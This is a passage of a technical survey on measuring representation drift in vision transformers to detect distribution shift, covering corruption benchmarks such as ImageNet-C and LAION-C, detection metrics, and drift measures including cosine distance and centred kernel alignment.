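# Representation drift across layers as a sign of distribution shift in vision transformers

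## Vision transformers, distribution shift and the detection task

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares, turns each into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of near-identical processing units, called blocks, before it predicts what the image shows. The vectors at a given depth are the network's representation of the image at that depth. Blur, sensor noise or heavy compression changes these vectors as well as the pixels. *Representation drift* is this change in the vectors, measured against a stated reference.

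Drift matters to people who run image classifiers because a classifier returns a class for every image it receives, including images from a camera with a fogged lens. The correct labels for those images usually arrive late or never, so nobody can compute the model's accuracy on them. The model's internal vectors, however, can be collected with little extra computation. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) pooled one vector per block or stage in six networks and computed an anomaly score from them, which added 0.29 to 0.36 milliseconds per image on a single graphics card. It is harder to determine whether the vectors give a usable warning, because that depends on which vectors are used, the kind of shift and the reference they are compared with.

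### From pixels to a prediction

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from machine translation, to images with as few modifications as they could. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map, the patch embedding, turns each patch into a vector whose width $D$ stays the same throughout the network. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the paper's three models, $D$ also happens to be 768. The model has 12 blocks and 86 million parameters.

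The network then puts one more vector, the class token, in front of the 196. The class token starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information about the image as it passes through the blocks. The network adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 vectors, or tokens, so that identical patches of sky at the top left and bottom right have different vectors.

Every block has two parts. Write $z_{l-1}$ for the tokens that enter block $l$:

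$$z'_l = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{l-1})) + z_{l-1}$$

$$z_l = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_l)) + z'_l$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention. For each token, the network computes weights over all 197 tokens from how well their contents match that token's, then takes the weighted sum of transformed versions of them. ViT-Base does this in 12 parallel heads. MLP is the feedforward network, whose two layers process each token separately. Inside the blocks, information therefore passes from one patch to another, or from a patch to the class token, only through self-attention.

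The term after each plus sign is the residual connection. A block never replaces its input; it adds an update to a running total. If $a_l$ is the attention update and $m_l$ the feedforward update of block $l$, the last block's output is simply

$$z_L = z_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

In measuring drift, we can subtract the vector at layer 5 from the vector at layer 6 to get exactly what block 6 added, because all layers share one width and one running total. A disturbance that enters with the pixels stays in that total unless a later update cancels it, and later updates may enlarge it because each is computed from the disturbed total.

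To make a prediction, the network applies a final layer normalisation to the class token and feeds the result to a classification head. The head outputs one number per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities.

### What to read at each layer

ViT-Base represents one image with 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers at every layer. Most studies of drift reduce these to a single vector, but they do so in different ways. De la Jara and colleagues use each model's own summary, usually the class token. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, average the patch tokens and leave out the class token. Other studies can use the attention update or the feedforward update alone, before the block adds it to the running total.

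The class token and the patch average produce different drift curves from the same images. Before the first block, the class token is identical for every image, clean or corrupted, so its drift starts at zero. The patch average already differs at that point because the pixels differ. The layer where drift appears to begin may therefore depend on the readout. Averaging also dilutes local changes. If a smudge changes only one of 196 patch tokens, by a vector $v$, the mean moves by only $v/196$. The class token may register the smudge more strongly or hardly at all, depending on how much it attends to that patch. De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge this limit for their own one-vector readout and suggest using patch-level trajectories to catch spatially concentrated anomalies.

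The output of the last block passes through a layer normalisation before it reaches the classification head. Normalisation discards most of the information in a vector's overall length, so a corruption that mainly stretched or shrank the class token would show up in the block's output but mostly disappear after normalisation.

### Covariate, semantic and label shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the reference data and the distribution of the images the model receives in use. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs of animals might be given blurry ones.

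A covariate shift changes how images look but not their correct labels. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog should still be labelled "dog". Corruptions such as noise, fog and compression, which the standard benchmarks apply at graded strengths, are all covariate shifts.

In a semantic shift, the model receives images from classes it never learned, so it has no correct answer to give. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for detectors, gives the example of a car shown to an animal classifier.

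Label shift changes only how often each known class occurs. For example, a wildlife camera might be moved from a valley where half the animals are deer and half are foxes to one where a tenth are deer and the rest are foxes. Each new picture still looks like the old pictures of its class, so no single image is unusual. But the average representation over many images shifts by 0.4 times the difference between the fox average and the deer average.

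The common term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) blurs these distinctions. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses it for images of known classes with altered backgrounds, pixels, textures or styles. The OpenOOD v1.5 paper uses it for images of unknown classes and counts the blurred dog as in-distribution. This difference affects how detectors are judged. In OpenOOD v1.5's "full-spectrum" test, flagging the blurred dog is an error, though it would be a success for someone who wants to know that the lens is dirty. Some test sets also mix the two kinds of shift. The first version of the benchmark, presented in *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), pairs photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, with handwritten digits as a "far" case. Both the classes and the look of the images change in such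 cases, so a high score doesn't show which change the detector responded to.

### One image or a window

Detection comes in two forms, the first of which tests a single image. A detector computes a score $S(x)$, which is higher for more unusual images, and flags the image when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ for some threshold $\lambda$. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra et al., 2021), for example, takes the class token from the last layer of a vision transformer and measures its distance to the nearest class average, adjusting for the spread of each class. It also tries the softmax probability of the predicted class, where a low value suggests an unusual image. Neither score requires a clean copy of the new image.

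The second form of the task tests whether a window, meaning a batch of images tested together, could have come from the same distribution as the reference set. The detector computes one statistic for the whole batch, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of images within each of two sets with their similarity across the sets. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used it to measure the distance between whole image collections. A window test can detect label shift, which is not visible in any single image, but it cannot identify which images in the batch are anomalous.

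In both forms of the task, the new images have no labels available. Many detectors, including the one by Koner and colleagues, do use labels for the reference set to compute class averages. Examples of the shift itself are often unavailable. Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution dataset to tune their method, though they report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. De la Jara and colleagues fit and tune on in-distribution images only, which is closer to the situation of someone who doesn't know what will go wrong with the camera.

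### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten images from 1 to 10. Five are clean, with scores 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Five are corrupted, with scores 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The results depend on the threshold:

| Flag images that score at least | Clean images flagged | Corrupted images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 6 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The middle column gives the false alarm rate, the share of unshifted images that the detector flags: 40%, 20% and 0%.

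AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image scores higher than a randomly chosen unshifted one. In this example, the five corrupted and five clean images form 25 pairs. The corrupted image that scores 4 ranks above three clean images, those that score 6, 7 and 8 each rank above four, and the one that scores 10 ranks above all five. The corrupted image therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.5 for chance.

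FPR95, the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", evaluates a detector at one threshold. Published values can mislead because papers differ on which images count as positive. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution images as positive. They set the threshold so that 95% of those pass, and FPR95 is the share of shifted images that also pass. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) counts anomalies as positive. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of normal images that raise a false alarm. The same detector and scores can therefore give two different values. With five images a side, 95% rounds up to all five. On Liang and colleagues' definition, the threshold must be above 9, four of the five corrupted images pass, and FPR95 is 80%. On the other definition, the threshold drops to 4, two clean images raise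 false alarms, and FPR95 is 40%.

OpenOOD treated in-distribution images as positive in its 2022 version but switched to OOD images in v1.5. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses the older convention. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, which stays the same when the classes are swapped and the score is reversed. Liang and colleagues' convention has a practical advantage, because an operator can find the threshold that passes 95% of clean images using only a reference set. The threshold that catches 95% of corrupted images depends on corrupted images nobody has seen yet.

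Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how rare shifted images are. If 1% of 10,000 images are corrupted and a detector catches 80% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, it raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one anomaly for every five normal images, a much higher proportion of anomalies than most cameras would record.

Statistical power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a shift is present, at a fixed false alarm rate. For single images, power is the detection rate, so Liang and colleagues' FPR95 is one minus the power at a 5% false alarm rate. For windows of images, power grows with window size. For example, a mild corruption might raise the average score by 0.3 of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread with and without the corruption, and the images are independent, the AUROC for one image is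 about 0.58, barely above chance, and the power at a 5% false alarm rate is about 9%. Averaging the scores over 10 images raises the power to about 24%, and averaging over 100 raises it to about 91%. Consecutive frames from one camera are far from independent, so the real gain will be smaller.

### Drift relative to what

Drift is a difference between two representations. A network's representation depends on the input, the layer, and the weights, which change during training. Researchers vary each of these and use similar terms for the resulting differences.

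In a toy network with two layers and two-number representations, a clean image gives (1, 0) at layer 1 and (3, 0) at layer 2, while its blurred copy gives (1, 1) and then (3, 0). With the model fixed, the drift between the two inputs is 1 at layer 1 and 0 at layer 2, because the second layer removes the effect of the blur. This is paired drift, and measuring it requires the clean copy. Between layers, the clean image's representation moves a distance of 2 and the blurred image's moves about 2.24. If further training changes the clean image's layer-2 representation to (0, 3), that representation has moved by about 4.24 between training steps, even though the image is the same. If training rotated every image's layer-2 vector by 90 degrees in the same direction, the distances among images at that layer would not change, and a classification head that rotated with them would make the same predictions.

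A drift of 2.24 has no meaning without a stated reference. Drift between layers is convenient to measure because it needs only one pass of one image, but every image's representation changes between layers, even when the image is clean. A value of 2.24 is therefore evidence of distribution shift only when compared with the range typical of a reference set. Paired drift isolates the effect of the blur by comparing the blurred image with a clean version of the same image, which is seldom available outside a laboratory. Measuring drift between training steps requires the earlier weights or stored copies of the earlier vectors.

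Sabour and colleagues use two of these meanings in one study. They train small add-on modules to bring a corrupted image's vectors closer to those of a cleaner version of the same image, which is a paired comparison. For analysis, they also divide an image's average step length between layers by the straight-line distance from its first representation to its last. This ratio requires only a single pass and no clean copy. Its distributions for clean and corrupted images move further apart as the corruption grows stronger.

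## Corruption benchmarks and what they count as a shift

Measuring paired drift requires a clean copy of every corrupted image, so researchers start with clean images and corrupt them with software. The standard dataset made this way is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They built it from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

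### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

The 15 corruptions fall into four groups. The noise group has Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. The blur group has defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom. The weather group has snow, frost on the lens, fog and brightness. The digital group has contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption comes in five severities, so there are 75 conditions, and 50,000 validation images yield 3.75 million corrupted ones. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied a corruption at fixed severity, for example by giving every image its own fog cloud.

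This design suits the study of drift because the clean original of every corrupted image is still available and all 75 versions of the test set contain the same photographs. The classes therefore occur equally often in each version, and neither label shift nor semantic shift can contribute to a measured difference. However, the published files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Anyone who wants to study the noise alone can regenerate the images from the released code.

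Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), one per group, for tuning a method without using the test corruptions. Some studies include these in the benchmark. Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, tested on 19 corruptions under the name ImageNet-C, so two averages "on ImageNet-C" may not cover the same corruptions.

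CIFAR-10-C is built from CIFAR-10 in the same way, and later studies also use CIFAR-100-C, its hundred-class counterpart. Studies of models that adapt during use present such conditions one after another. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to enlarge them seven times in each direction for a transformer that expects 224 by 224. One noisy pixel then becomes a blotch about seven pixels wide, which makes Gaussian noise coarser on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C.

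Severity numbers rank strengths within one corruption and are not comparable across corruptions. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, misclassifies 43.5% of clean validation images. Averaged over the five severities, its error is 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. Even within one corruption, higher severity does not always mean higher error. Chhipa and colleagues tested six self-supervised versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and found higher error at severity 2 than at severity 3 for snow, saturation and elastic stretching. For those three, a drift curve that rose steadily with severity would not match the error curve.

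### Corruption error

To compare classifiers across corruptions of unequal difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's results. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the share of images that network $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

Suppose a network misclassifies 40%, 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of images at the five severities of Gaussian noise. Its errors add up to 325. AlexNet's average error under Gaussian noise is 88.6%, so its five errors add up to 443. The network's corruption error for Gaussian noise is 325/443, or 0.73, usually written as 73. The mean of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

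A network can have a low corruption error simply because it is more accurate on everything. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's clean error first:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\right)}.$$

If the network in the example misclassifies 24% of clean images, its numerator is 325 − 120 = 205. AlexNet's is 443 − 217.5 = 225.5, and the ratio is 0.91. The network makes about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise reduces its accuracy nearly as much as it reduces AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a stronger version of this pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's.

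Corruption error is easily mistaken for an error rate, but it is a model's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's on the same corruption. ResNet-50's corruption error for brightness is 57 and AlexNet's error rate is 56.5%, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 32% of brightened images. Chhipa and colleagues seem to have mixed the two measures in one table. The caption describes the entries as error rates, but the row for an ordinary supervised ResNet-50 repeats the AlexNet-normalised values from 2019. Read as error rates, these values would mean that the supervised network misclassifies 57% of brightened images, more than any self-supervised network in the table.

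Both scores need correct labels and depend only on whether the network's top class is right. If the network still classifies a blurred image of a dog as a dog, that image adds nothing to the corruption error, no matter how far the blur has moved the network's internal vectors.

### Small changes in sequence

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P, the companion set to ImageNet-C, by turning each validation image into sequences of more than 30 slightly different frames. They used ten perturbations: Gaussian and shot noise, motion and zoom blur, snow, brightness, and small translations, rotations, tilts and changes of scale. In a translation sequence, the image moves one pixel per frame.

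The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. Take $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and let $k_i$ be the number of steps in sequence $i$ at which network $f$ changes its prediction. Then

$$\mathrm{FP}^f = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m(n-1)}.$$

If a network predicts dog, dog, wolf, dog, dog for five frames, the class changes at two of the four steps, so the flip probability is 50%. In a noise sequence, each later frame is a separately corrupted copy of the clean first frame, so the frames have no natural order. Each is therefore compared with the first frame instead of the previous one, and the same five predictions give one disagreement in four, or 25%.

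ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its prediction at 15.6% of steps when only the image's scale changed. A model can be less accurate under corruption but more stable. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but changes its prediction less often (66.9 against 72.8 on a scale where AlexNet is 100).

Flip probability requires no labels, only an earlier frame of the same scene, which a fixed camera roughly provides. Most operators would not want an alarm for perturbations as mild as those in ImageNet-P, and a drift detector that fired when an image moved by one pixel would be useless. ImageNet-P can therefore serve as a source of harmless change, though Hendrycks and Dietterich built it to test classifiers.

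### What ImageNet-C leaves out

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticized ImageNet-C early on for leaving out occlusions, translations and rotations, and introduced a replacement closer to real applications. ImageNet-P includes translations and rotations, but only in small steps.

A more damaging objection is that a network may do well because its training resembled the test. Engineers routinely alter training images at random, a practice called data augmentation, and some alterations look like ImageNet-C's corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions but allowed other distortions, such as uniform noise, which is similar to the Gaussian noise in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie examined this overlap in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*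 (2021) and built ImageNet-C-bar, which has ten other corruptions, including plasma noise, checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles and the rippling refraction seen under water. Li, Klein and colleagues summarize the result in *LAION-C* (2025), writing that augmentations meant to give general robustness worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions.

Overlap between training augmentations and benchmark corruptions also affects drift. Training on noisy images pushes a network toward similar representations of noisy and clean versions, which should shrink the paired drift for noise and affect drift for other corruptions less. Two models trained with different augmentations may therefore produce different drift curves on ImageNet-C for reasons that have little to do with their architecture.

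ImageNet-C's corruptions also don't account for how far objects are from the camera. A real lens blurs objects according to their distance, and real fog hides distant objects before near ones. Software can't reproduce these effects from the pixels alone. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses scene geometry to generate corruptions and adds natural occlusions by other objects. In a transformer, distance-dependent corruptions change some patches much more than others, and averaging over patches would partly hide this difference.

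Even these corruptions start from a finished digital image. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) instead changed how the photographs were taken. In a dark room, they displayed 2,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, on a large screen and photographed each one repeatedly with the ceiling lights on and off, varying the camera's ISO (sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs. Every test image has 64 versions, taken with 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures, each with the lights on and off. Some settings leave almost nothing recognisable in the picture.

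In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), Baek's group followed with ImageNet-ES Diverse, 192,000 photographs of objects that emit no light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the earlier set shows a glowing monitor under two lighting conditions, while the new one shows printed images under six, so ambient light has a more realistic effect.

A photograph of the screen differs from the source file even at ideal settings, because the picture has passed through a monitor, a lens and a sensor. A drift measurement from the source file to a dark photograph would include those differences, so a well-exposed photograph of the same screen is a better reference. The five automatic exposures per lighting condition are also useful, because the differences among them show how much a representation varies when nobody has deliberately changed anything.

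### When the training data already contain the corruptions

Blur and compression were new to a network trained only on ImageNet's fairly clean photographs. Today's large vision transformers are often trained on LAION, which contains hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images from the web, where blurry and badly compressed pictures are common. Li and colleagues argue that good results on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model was trained on such images.

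Li and colleagues' alternative, LAION-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur online. Mosaic rebuilds the image from small tiles of other pictures with matching colours. Glitched displaces bands of the image and shifts its colour channels. Vertical Lines redraws it in short strokes. Geometric Shapes and Stickers cover it with clutter, and Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid. Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, producing 131,040 images. They merged the labels into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could take the same test.

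Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C lies further from web data than ImageNet-C does. First, they searched LAION and easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's corruptions. Second, models score much lower on LAION-C, though this is weak evidence about distance, because an image can be hard simply because little of the object is visible. At the top intensity, the Stickers corruption hides about 92% of the object. Third, they passed the image sets through a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, and computed the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This calculation doesn't pair individual images, so it measures shift between whole collections. Part of the 40 must therefore come from ordinary differences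 between ImageNet photographs and web images, not from corruption.

Li and colleagues checked that the distorted images still contained usable information by fine-tuning a large transformer on the same distortions. Its accuracy on Vertical Lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so those images had kept most of the information. They concede that Mosaic and Stickers may be too difficult at the highest intensities.

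The objection that a model may have seen similar corruptions in training is strong against ImageNet-C as a test of generalisation, but weaker against it as a test of shift detection. If a camera's images were clear yesterday and are foggy today, they have departed from its reference set, even if the model saw a million foggy pictures in training. That familiarity could make the departure harder or easier to see in the model's vectors, because training may teach a model to ignore fog or to represent it distinctly.

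### Large transformers on the two benchmarks

Going by Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures, the ResNet-50 of 2019 classified about 39% of ImageNet-C images correctly, averaged over the 75 conditions. Chhipa and colleagues later compared ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer under the same self-supervised training and found that architecture affected how error responded to corruption. By 2025, Li and colleagues had assembled 40 models that each reached at least 60% on the thousand-class ImageNet-C. In their 16-class version, the scores of strong models cluster near the top.

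The same models differ more in accuracy on LAION-C. The accuracies below, in percent, come from Li and colleagues. The two columns use different numbers of classes, so the gap between them does not measure how much accuracy a model loses.

| Model or observer | Clean ImageNet, 1,000 classes | LAION-C, 16 classes |
|---|---|---|
| EVA giant transformer | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 Large transformer | 90.1 | 66.8 |
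| ViT-Large, trained with CLIP | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| ViT-Huge, trained with CLIP | 88.6 | 57.3 |
| ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | 85.5 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 81.2 | 19.9 |
| Best human observer | – | 55.2 |
| Average human observer | – | 47.0 |

Model size alone does not explain the ranking. ViT-Huge does no better than ViT-Large, and the two EVA models, which were trained partly by reconstructing hidden patches, beat both by about nine points. The EVA models also take larger input images, so their training method may not account for the whole gap.

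Accuracy varies widely between distortions, which the averages don't show. ViT-Large classifies 98.6% of Luminance Checkerboard images correctly but only 22.4% of Stickers images. Li and colleagues suggest that processing an image in patches may help with the checkerboard. On a 224-pixel image, the checkerboard's 14-by-14 grid matches the patches of ViT-Base exactly. But ViT-Base gets only 71.4%, far below ViT-Large, whose 14-pixel patches straddle the squares. Alignment between squares and patches therefore can't be the main reason for ViT-Large's high accuracy.

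Checkerboard images are visibly unusual, but ViT-Large classifies almost all of them correctly. Whether a detector should flag them depends on whether it is meant to catch unusual inputs or likely misclassifications.

### Should a detector flag a corrupted image?

Published benchmarks follow three incompatible rules.

| Rule | Corrupted image, classified correctly | Corrupted image, misclassified | Image of an unknown class |
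|---|---|---|---|
| Detect any shift | flag | flag | flag |
| Full-spectrum | pass | pass | flag |
| Detect likely failure | pass | flag | flag |

The first rule in this literature counts every covariate-shifted image as out-of-distribution. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces it to the tests of Generalized ODIN, a detector from 2020. The rule suits tasks such as detecting a dirty lens. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) applies it to windows of images, using ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Confusingly, the paper calls its experiments "full-spectrum" because they cover several kinds of shift, all of which the detector is supposed to find.

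In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues use the term for the second rule. Their full-spectrum test for ImageNet combines 45,000 clean images with 10,000 images drawn evenly from the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C. It also includes ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other artistic styles, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. All of these count as in-distribution because the model should classify them rather than reject them, and only images of unknown classes count as positive. *ImageNet-200*, the smaller version of the test, works the same way with 200 classes. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses this smaller version to evaluate a detector designed to ignore such changes.

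The ten images from the worked example of AUROC show how much a detector's results depend on what counts as a shift. The clean images scored 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the corrupted ones 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. Add five images of unknown classes with scores of 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5 and 11, and flag every image that scores at least 6. The detector flags four of the five corrupted images and one of the five clean ones. If it is meant to warn of a lens problem, it detects 80% of the corrupted images with a 20% false alarm rate. The full-spectrum rule counts corrupted images of known classes as normal, so all five of those flags are false alarms, and the false alarm rate on known classes is 50%. The AUROC for unknown classes is 0.80 against clean images alone and 0.68 against clean and corrupted images together.

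Zhang and colleagues report results for ASH, a detector that prunes a network's late activations, on ResNet-50. In the standard test, which has no corrupted images, ASH reaches an AUROC of 78.17% on unknown classes close to ImageNet's. If corrupted images received the same distribution of scores as those unknown classes, ASH would also reach about 78% at detecting corruption. As a full-spectrum detector, however, it would be at chance (50%) in telling unknown classes from corrupted images of known ones.

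The overall AUROC would hide much of this, because the AUROC against a mixed set is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by the number of images in each. With 45,000 clean and 10,000 corrupted images, the mixed set gives 73%, but with equal numbers it gives 64%. A full-spectrum score therefore depends on how many corrupted images the benchmark includes. Because the same pool also contains styles and resampled photographs, the score can't isolate how the detector treats corruption.

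*ImageNet-OOD* plots scores on ImageNet-C and finds that every tested detector responds to the covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues report that all the methods they tried struggled significantly in the full-spectrum setting. But detectors do not respond to all corrupted images equally. Baek and colleagues scored ImageNet-ES photographs with three common detectors on EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. The scores clearly separated clean images from images of unknown textures, but the scores of re-photographed images spread over the whole range between them. This evidence suggests that most detectors designed for unknown classes would work poorly both as alarms for lens problems and as full-spectrum detectors, since they flag some corrupted images and pass others.

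New methods are still usually tested on how well they separate clean images of known classes from images of unknown classes. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports an AUROC of 81.48% for its detector on ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, compared with 72.35% for a common baseline. Neither figure includes corrupted images of known classes, so either detector could flag all such images or none without changing its published AUROC.

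The third rule avoids treating all corrupted images alike. Baek and colleagues favour a version by Averly and Chao, which they call model-specific. An image counts as acceptable if it belongs to a known class and the model classifies it correctly. A slightly dimmed photo of a dog passes if the model still recognises it, but a dog lost in noise does not, nor does a clean photo of a dog that the model classifies as a wolf. This suits an operator who cares only about wrong answers, but it makes the label depend on the model. The same checkerboard image could be acceptable for ViT-Large and a target for ResNet-50, and updating the model could change the label. The rule would also give no warning when a lens has begun to fog but has not yet caused errors. An early warning is useful because someone can clean the lens or change the exposure. Baek and colleagues found that good camera settings alone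 let EfficientNet perform about as well as much heavier transformers.

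## Ways to measure representation drift

Researchers measure drift with many different formulas, and a corruption that looks severe under one can score exactly zero under another. Four points in a plane are enough to show why. Suppose a network with two-number representations gives four clean images, at some layer, the vectors

$$(1,0),\quad (0,1),\quad (-1,0),\quad (0,-1).$$

One corruption adds (3, 0) to every vector. Another swaps the first two vectors, so that image 1 has (0, 1) and image 2 has (1, 0), and leaves the other two vectors unchanged.

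### Distance from an image to its clean copy

The representation of clean image $i$ at layer $l$ is $h_l(x_i)$, and that of its corrupted copy is $h_l(\tilde{x}_i)$. The paired Euclidean distance between them is $\|h_l(\tilde{x}_i) - h_l(x_i)\|$. Adding (3, 0) moves every representation by 3. The exchange moves two representations by $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and leaves the other two in place, so the mean paired distance is about 0.71.

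Raw distances are hard to compare between layers because vectors at different depths have different lengths. If clean vectors have an average length of 10 at layer 2 and 40 at layer 11, and a corruption moves them by 2 and 6, the raw drift triples with depth. As a share of vector length, it falls from 20% to 15%. Sabour and colleagues therefore use relative drift, which divides the mean paired distance over $N$ images by the mean length of the clean vectors at the same layer:

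$$\delta_l = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \|h_l(\tilde{x}_i) - h_l(x_i)\|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \|h_l(x_i)\|}.$$

They then average $\delta_l$ over all layers, including the input embedding, to get one number for each corruption at each severity. The four clean points all have length 1, so their relative drift is 3 for the addition and 0.71 for the exchange.

Average vector length is a good scale for drift only if it reflects how far apart the images are, and it may not, because the vectors of all images can share a large common component. If the same four points were centred on (10, 0) instead of the origin, their average length would be about 10, and adding (3, 0) would give a relative drift of 0.30 instead of 3, even though the distances among the images would be unchanged. Dividing by the mean distance of the clean vectors from their own centre gives 3 in both cases, so it is a safer scale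 when the common component differs between layers.

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$1 - \frac{h_l(\tilde{x}_i)\cdot h_l(x_i)}{\|h_l(\tilde{x}_i)\|\,\|h_l(x_i)\|}.$$

Cosine distance ignores changes in length. A corruption that doubled every vector would have a relative drift of 1 and a cosine distance of 0. Cosine distance also depends on an image's original vector, even when the displacement is the same. Adding (3, 0) to (1, 0) gives a cosine distance of 0 because the direction doesn't change. Adding it to (0, 1) or (0, −1) gives 0.68, and adding it to (−1, 0) gives 2, the largest possible value.

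All three measures need the clean copy.

### Centred kernel alignment

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare networks trained from different random starting points, rather than to measure drift. The individual dimensions of these networks' vectors don't correspond, so CKA compares how each network arranges the same images relative to one another.

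Stack the vectors of $n$ images as the rows of a matrix $X$, stack the vectors of the same images under the second condition as the rows of $Y$, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA, the usual version, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. There is an easier way to picture it. The dot products between all pairs of images fill an $n$ by $n$ table for each condition, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is read as one long list.

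For the four clean points, the table has 1 in the four diagonal cells, which compare each image with itself, −1 in the four cells that compare opposite images, and 0 elsewhere. Image 1 is opposite image 3, and image 2 is opposite image 4. Subtracting the column means removes the effect of adding (3, 0), so CKA is 1. After the exchange, image 1 is opposite image 4, and image 2 is opposite image 3. The two tables now both have nonzero entries only on the diagonal, which contributes 4 to the numerator. Each table's squared entries add up to 8, so CKA is 4/8, or 0.5.

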